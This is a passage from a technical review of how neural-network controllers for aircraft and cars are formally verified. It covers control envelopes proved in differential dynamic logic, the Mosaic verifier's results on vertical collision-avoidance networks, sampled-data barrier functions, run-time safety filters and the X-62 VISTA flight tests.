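Lützow and colleagues tested the guarantee in 2,400 repetitions, each with 50 to 200 recorded runs. The guarantee holds with 99 per cent confidence, so measured coverage could acceptably fall below the promised level in up to 24 repetitions, and it did so in five.

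These coverage levels are low for collision avoidance. By the same formula, a model with five widths would need about 235,000 recorded runs to cover 99.99 per cent of new runs at that confidence. A flight-test programme can't produce that many. A detailed simulator can, but its recordings show only that the simple model covers the simulator's behaviour, not the aircraft's.

The guarantee also assumes the runs were recorded under the same conditions as later use. If test pilots fly unusually demanding manoeuvres, the percentage applies to manoeuvres of that kind, not to ordinary operation. An aircraft with a heavier load or a slower data link may need new recordings.

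Engineers may be able to test the aircraft one part at a time. Lützow, Urbano and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems*, prove that models of separate parts remain reachset-conformant when connected, even in a feedback loop. They demonstrate this on a car's braking system. After a design change, engineers can widen the ranges immediately and narrow them again when they have new measurements. For ACAS Xu, the parts could be the sensors, the data link and the aircraft's response to a turn command. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published measured ranges for these parts together with a closed-loop proof for the 45 networks.

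## Safety without a time limit: control envelopes and barrier functions

Following a controller's possible behaviour through time gets harder with every decision, and a proof that covers 20 seconds of flight doesn't cover what happens afterwards. Another approach removes the time limit by splitting the problem in two. The first step is to prove, without involving the network, that a simple rule keeps the machine safe for ever. The second is to check with a network verifier that every action the network chooses obeys the rule. This check concerns single decisions, which network verifiers handle much better than long runs.

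A control envelope is a rule that lists, for each state, the actions proved safe and lets the controller choose among them.

### A rule for following a car

Suppose a car is closing at v = 20 m/s on a car ahead that drives at constant speed. The rear car can brake at up to B = 5 m/s² and accelerate at up to A = 2 m/s². Under full braking, it closes another v²/(2B) = 40 m before it matches the speed of the car ahead, so the cars will collide if the gap is below 40 m.

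A careless rule would let the car accelerate whenever the gap is more than 40 m. But the controller may not act again for T seconds, and in that time the car closes another vT + AT²/2 metres. Its closing speed also rises to v + AT, so it then needs more room to brake. The car may therefore accelerate only if the gap is larger than

vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/(2B)

For T = 1 s this is 20 + 1 + 48.4 = 69.4 m. Putting other accelerations in place of A gives the gap that each action needs:

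| Action | T ignored | T = 0.1 s | T = 1 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate at 2 m/s² | 40 m | 42.8 m | 69.4 m |
| Hold speed | 40 m | 42.0 m | 60.0 m |
| Brake at 2 m/s² | 40 m | 41.2 m | 51.4 m |
| Brake at 5 m/s² | 40 m | 40.0 m | 40.0 m |

If T is one second and the car accelerates at a gap of 45 m, it is 24 m from the car ahead a second later and closing at 22 m/s. Even if it brakes fully from then on, it hits the other car at more than 15 m/s.

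### Covering every moment

Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer use a similar car as their running example in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*. They describe the car and its controller as a hybrid program, which combines ordinary program steps with differential equations.

1. Choose any acceleration that the envelope permits.
2. Set a clock to zero.
3. Let the car move according to its equations of motion. The motion may stop at any moment until the clock reaches T.

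The program can repeat this cycle any number of times. Because the motion may stop at any moment, every moment of every drive is the end of some run of the program. A proof that no run ends in a collision therefore also covers the time between decisions. Teuber and colleagues write the proof in differential dynamic logic, a formal logic for hybrid programs, and check it with the theorem prover KeYmaera X.

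The proof has no time limit because it works by induction. It uses an invariant, a condition that stays true throughout the drive. Here the invariant is that the gap is positive and at least v²/(2B). If it holds at the start of a cycle, every permitted action keeps it true through the start of the next cycle. The car therefore stays safe however long the trip lasts.

The envelope also needs a condition for cars that brake and then fall back within one period. Suppose a car is 11 cm behind another, closing at 1 m/s, and brakes at 4 m/s² for half a second. The calculated gap is then 11 cm again and the cars are moving apart, so a check at the decision points finds nothing wrong. But the car needed 12.5 cm to stop closing, so it has already hit the car in front. The envelope rules this out by requiring enough room to stop closing whenever the closest approach falls inside the period.

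The clock also allows for irregular timing. A controller that acts every 0.1 seconds, or at varying intervals of up to a second, only produces runs that the program for T = 1 s already contains, so a network that passes the check for one second needs no new proof at a higher control rate. A shorter T also makes the check easier because the envelope permits more actions, whereas a faster controller was harder to verify with the cell-based methods used for the taxiing aircraft.

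### Checking the network against the envelope

In every state where the invariant holds, the network must output an action that the envelope permits. A verifier searches for a state where the invariant holds but the network's action is forbidden. Teuber and colleagues prove that if no such state exists, the car is as safe with the network in control as it is with the envelope.

This is an open-loop property, like the ten that Katz and colleagues checked with Reluplex, but it comes from a proof about the motion, so satisfying it is enough for closed-loop safety.

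The condition is awkward for existing verifiers because it contains v², while most of them accept only linear conditions. It also combines many cases with "and" and "or". Teuber and colleagues developed a method called Mosaic to deal with both problems:

1. Enclose each curve between straight-line pieces.
2. Divide the possible inputs into regions that don't overlap, so that only linear conditions apply in each. Collect all the forbidden outputs for a region into one query.
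3. Run an existing network verifier on each query. It returns the parts of the region where the network might break the rule.
4. Check each of these parts against the original curved condition. A ReLU network consists of linear pieces, so within each part a single linear formula can replace the whole network. An exact solver can then tell whether the violation is real.

Step 2 saves a lot of work. For one of the aircraft networks below, splitting up the condition in the obvious way could have produced 39 trillion cases, but Mosaic needed only about 19,000 queries. Step 4 removes the false alarms that the straight lines cause, which makes the method complete for ReLU networks.

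Teuber and colleagues tested the method on a car controller with four layers of 64 neurons and found that the controller chose a forbidden action for about 3 per cent of inputs. Some of these actions led to crashes in simulation. They retrained the network twice, starting about 13 per cent of the training runs in the regions where it had failed. The retrained network passed the check everywhere except at very small gaps, where an emergency brake could take over. The check took 124 seconds.

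Of the four tools tried for comparison, all of which follow the closed loop through time, only NNV proved anything. It took 711 seconds to show that the car was safe for a tenth of a second from 0.009 per cent of the states. The comparison favours the envelope method, because the measured time leaves out the difficult reasoning about motion, which had already been done.

In another test, Teuber and colleagues trained a network to steer an airship around obstacles in gusty wind. It flew 30,000 simulated time steps without a crash, but the verifier then found potentially unsafe actions in large parts of the input space. The simulated gusts were random, so they almost never formed the sequences that would have caused a crash.

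### Envelopes for vertical avoidance

For aircraft, Teuber and colleagues took their envelope from work by Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, who published formal proofs in 2015 for ACAS X, the family of systems that includes ACAS Xu. The proofs concern vertical advisories, such as "climb at 1,500 ft per minute or more". Jeannin and colleagues showed that the original ACAS X proposal could give unsafe advice and worked out the states in which each advisory is safe.

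*Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) describes two versions of its basic rule, under which an advisory is safe if the aircraft can follow it indefinitely without needing another one. One version requires the aircraft to be far enough apart at every future time. This is easy to understand and to use in a proof, but slow to check, because it covers infinitely many times. The other version splits the encounter into cases and gives a formula for each, which an aircraft's computer can evaluate quickly.

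Teuber and colleagues checked neural networks for vertical avoidance with six layers of 45 neurons each. They covered height differences of up to 8,000 ft, ownship vertical speeds of up to 100 ft/s and times to the encounter of between 6 and 40 seconds, with the intruder in level flight. The result depended on the previous advisory:

| Previous advisory | Result | Regions with violations | Time for the full check |
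|---|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | proved | none | 0.35 h |
| Do not descend | proved | none | 0.28 h |
| Descend at 1,500 ft/min or more | failed | 49,428 | 5.45 h |
| Climb at 1,500 ft/min or more | failed | 34,658 | 5.18 h |
| Strengthen descent to 1,500 ft/min | failed | 5,360 | 4.05 h |
| Strengthen climb to 1,500 ft/min | failed | 11,323 | 4.89 h |
| Strengthen descent to 2,500 ft/min | failed | 5,259 | 3.66 h |
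| Strengthen climb to 2,500 ft/min | failed | 7,846 | 4.45 h |

In one of the violations, the aircraft has been told to climb, but the network then advises it to descend. A near mid-air collision occurs six seconds later, although a different advisory would have avoided it.

The method lists all the violations, which helps engineers retrain the network or add a fallback. The number of regions with violations doesn't measure the danger, because each region is one linear piece of the network and the pieces vary in size. A violation also doesn't always end in a collision, since the next advisory may correct the mistake.

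The two proofs may not cover a whole flight, because the previous advisory can change. If the network advises a climb after "do not climb", the next decision falls under a previous advisory for which the check failed. The check also leaves out "clear of conflict", so it can't detect when the network fails to give advice that is needed. When Teuber and colleagues let the intruder climb or descend, they found violations for "do not climb" and "do not descend" as well.

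These failures need not contradict Julian and Kochenderfer's proof for VerticalCAS. That proof covers only states reachable from the start of an encounter, whereas the envelope check covers every state in which a safe advisory still exists. Some of those states may never occur when the network has been in control from the beginning.

The proof for "do not climb" needed the exact check in step 4, because the linear approximation alone produced false alarms. Teuber and colleagues therefore conclude that the linear approximations Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues used in 2019 wouldn't have been enough for this proof.

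### Barrier functions

A barrier function expresses a safety rule as a single number. It is a function h of the state that is positive in the safe region, zero on its boundary and negative outside. For a controller that acts continuously, the usual condition is

dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0, for example α(h) = kh. Far from the boundary, h may fall quickly. The closer the system gets to the boundary, the more slowly h may fall, and on the boundary it may not fall at all. A system that starts in the safe region therefore never leaves it.

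For a controller that acts in steps, the corresponding condition compares one decision point with the next:

h(next state) ≥ (1 − γ) h(current state), with 0 < γ ≤ 1

If h is positive now, it can't be negative at the next decision point.

Neither condition protects a real machine that holds each command for a whole period. Suppose a robot is 1 m from a wall and its controller sets its speed directly. If h is the distance to the wall and α(h) = 3h, the robot may approach at up to 3 m/s from there. A continuous controller would slow the robot as it neared the wall, so it would never reach it. But if the controller holds 3 m/s for half a second, enough time to travel 1.5 m, the robot hits the wall. *Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems with Input Delays* (2020) also notes that the continuous condition relies on a controller that computes and applies its commands continuously.

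The condition for steps fails in a different way. Let h be the distance between two aircraft minus 500 ft. In the head-on pass, they are 1,200 ft apart at two successive decision points, so h is 700 ft both times. The condition holds for every permitted value of γ, even though the aircraft collided between the two points.

### A margin for held commands

The remedy is to demand more than the basic condition at each decision point, so that some safety is left for the time in between. Breeden, Garg and Panagou (2021), in *Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems*, compare several margins. With positive h meaning safe, one of their conditions is

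dh/dt ≥ −α(h) + LTΔ

Here Δ is the fastest the state can change, so TΔ is the farthest it can move in one period. L bounds how much the difference between the two sides of the basic condition can change per unit of movement. If the stronger condition holds at the decision point, the basic one holds throughout the period.

This margin can be very cautious. If the robot's top speed is 3 m/s, the margin keeps it 1.5 m from the wall, the farthest it could travel in one period.

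Breeden and colleagues obtain a smaller margin by bounding how sharply h can curve downwards. If η is a bound on that curvature, the condition becomes

dh/dt ≥ −(γ/T)h + ½Tη

Let h₀ be the value at the decision point. After t seconds, h is at least

(1 − γt/T)h₀ + ½ηt(T − t)

Neither term is negative between times 0 and T, so h stays at or above zero throughout. Breeden and colleagues prove that this margin is at most half the other one. For the robot the curvature is zero, because its speed is constant while it holds a command. With γ = 1, it may approach at 2 m/s from 1 m away, which brings it exactly to the wall after half a second.

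For the car, the second condition gives the same result as the envelope. Let h be the gap minus the braking distance v²/(2B). At 20 m/s, accelerating at 2 m/s² makes h fall at 28 m/s, and η is 2.8 m/s². With γ = 1 and T = 1 s, the condition requires h to be at least 28 + 1.4 = 29.4 m. Adding the braking distance of 40 m gives a minimum gap of 69.4 m.

For full braking, the condition requires a gap of 41.4 m, while the envelope requires only 40 m. The condition is stricter because η has to allow for the worst command the controller could give. If the gap is between these values, no action satisfies the condition, although full braking would be safe. A designer therefore also has to show that the car never enters that range, or provide a fallback for it.

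*Zero-Order Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems* (2024) avoids derivatives by predicting the state at the end of the sampling period. The condition on h at that time includes a margin for the motion between samples, so the guarantee covers every moment. The method also works for limits that depend on both the command and the state.

### From a discrete proof to continuous time

Designers can also train a barrier function as a second neural network, alongside the controller. A verifier must then show that the barrier condition holds for every state in the operating range. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) explain in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* how to do this with a tool built for single networks. The user combines the controller, the equations of motion and the barrier function into one formula. The tool computes a lower bound for the formula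 over a box of states, and if the bound is positive, the condition holds throughout the box. Otherwise, it splits the box and tries again, processing tens of thousands of boxes at once on a graphics processor.

Most of these checks use a model that jumps from one time step to the next. Zhou, Wu and Yang (2026), in *Neural Cooperative Reach-While-Avoid Certificates for Interconnected Systems*, carry the result over to continuous time by adding a margin for the error that the jumps introduce. They work with groups of vehicles, each with its own barrier function. The verifier computes the average rate of change of h over one step and checks that it exceeds the required rate by at least

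½T(L_h L_x + L_r)M + L_h ε

M is the maximum rate at which the state can change, and L_x bounds how much the equations of motion vary between nearby states. L_h bounds the slope of h, and L_r bounds how much the rate of change of h varies between nearby states. The first part of the margin covers the difference between a straight jump and the real curved path, and is proportional to the time step. The second part covers the error ε of a learned model of the motion, which shorter steps don't reduce.

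Zhou and colleagues alternate between training and checking. When the verifier finds a state that breaks the condition, they add it and 20 slightly altered copies to the training data, then train again. For three automated vehicles following a leader, this took about 37 minutes. With six vehicles it took two hours, and with 30 it didn't finish. But vehicles in a long platoon interact with their neighbours in the same way as those in a short one, so the proof for three vehicles also covers platoons of 30 or 300.

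The theorem has three weaknesses in practice. Zhou and colleagues measure ε on a grid of test points, and the learned model could be less accurate between them. Their proof also uses a value of M that includes the motion of neighbouring vehicles, while the formula in the theorem uses only the vehicle's own. The larger value is the safe one to use. Finally, the proof assumes that the controller reacts continuously to the state. The proof accounts for the difference between a discrete calculation and continuous motion, but a controller that holds its commands would need a further margin, like the one from Breeden and colleagues.

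These methods have come to handle larger networks. In 2024, Teuber and colleagues wrote that related work on safety without a time limit had not gone beyond 30 neurons in similar settings, while their own largest network had 270 neurons.

### Monitors and safety filters

If a network fails the check, or is too large to check, the envelope can still protect the machine during operation through a run-time monitor, which tests each action before the machine carries it out. The ModelPlex method, which Teuber and colleagues also use in their proof, turns a proved envelope into a formula that classifies a proposed action in the current state as "permitted" or "forbidden".

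Suppose the car is 55 m behind the other car, closing at 20 m/s, and T is one second. If the network's output is to hold speed, the monitor rejects it because holding speed requires a gap of 60 m, and the software brakes instead. The formula allows for one second of movement, so the monitor doesn't have to run between decisions. Nothing has to be proved about the network, but the monitor, the sensors and the brakes all have to work.

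A safety filter changes an unsafe command instead of simply rejecting it. Many filters solve a small optimisation problem to find the safe command closest to the original. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, use a simpler method that mixes the pilot's command with a backup manoeuvre:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot + λ × backup, where λ = e^(−βh) for h ≥ 0

On the boundary of the safe region, h is zero and λ is 1, so the backup has full control. With β = 1, its share of the control falls to half at h = 0.7 and about 5 per cent at h = 3.

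To calculate h, the software predicts what would happen if the aircraft immediately began its backup manoeuvre, a level turn through 180 degrees. h is the smallest safety margin during the predicted turn or a measure of whether the turn ends safely, whichever is smaller. As long as h isn't negative, the aircraft has a safe way out. With this method, the designers don't have to find a formula for the safe region, but they still need a backup manoeuvre that works.

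### The F-16 flight tests

Singletary and colleagues tested their filter on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16 fighter, at Edwards Air Force Base in September 2024. They believe this was the first use of barrier functions to control a full-size fixed-wing aircraft. A human pilot flew 14 test scenarios over five flights and tried to break the limits.

In one test, the aircraft had to stay between 18,700 and 22,700 ft. In others, it had to stay on one side of an invisible boundary, sometimes with a minimum altitude as well. The filter kept the aircraft within the altitude and position limits throughout, including during a ten-minute test in which the pilot repeatedly tried to break several limits. In one scenario, the filter banked the aircraft to 75 degrees to fly along the boundary while the pilot tried to turn towards the boundary.

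The load on the aircraft briefly exceeded its 4 g limit by a fraction of a g. The filter had kept its commands below 4 g, and in the model the actual load approaches the commanded load smoothly without exceeding it. The real control system is more complicated and overshot the command. Singletary and colleagues suggest capping the commands at a lower load or using a better model of the control system.

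The aircraft also bobbed when the pilot pushed against an altitude limit, because control kept shifting between the pilot and the backup. A stronger backup would reduce this but leave the pilot with less control. Near the minimum altitude, the filter intervened earlier than necessary.

The model includes the time the aircraft takes to roll, which makes it more realistic than one with instant turns. But the safety theorem behind the filter assumes commands that change continuously with the state, so it doesn't by itself cover a computer that updates them at intervals. The tests involved no neural network and no second aircraft. Singletary and colleagues list collision avoidance as future work, which would require an evasive backup manoeuvre and a safety function based on the distance between the aircraft.

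### Finding a rule that holds

The hardest part of the envelope method is often finding the envelope. *Automating Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners* (2022) estimates that the ACAS X proof took hundreds of hours of human work. It describes how to generate the formula for the safe region automatically from an aircraft's planned path and shape, which removes much of this work for suitable problems.

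An envelope also guarantees safety only if its assumptions about the surroundings hold. The car example assumes that the car ahead never brakes. If that car is driving at 10 m/s, the car behind is driving at 30 m/s, and both start braking at their maximum of 5 m/s² at the same moment, the car ahead stops after 10 m and the car behind after 90 m. The gap must then be at least 80 m instead of 40 m, so a network that obeys the original envelope could still crash. For aircraft, *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) models the encounter as a game in which the intruder can make its own decisions.

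The 45 ACAS Xu networks have 300 hidden neurons each, only slightly more than the vertical networks that Teuber and colleagues checked. Size alone wouldn't rule out using the same method, although the ACAS Xu networks have more inputs. But the method would first need a proven envelope for horizontal turns, which would also have to limit the intruder's turns. The envelope's conditions would probably contain sines and cosines, and the current version of Mosaic handles only polynomials. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published an envelope proof for these networks.
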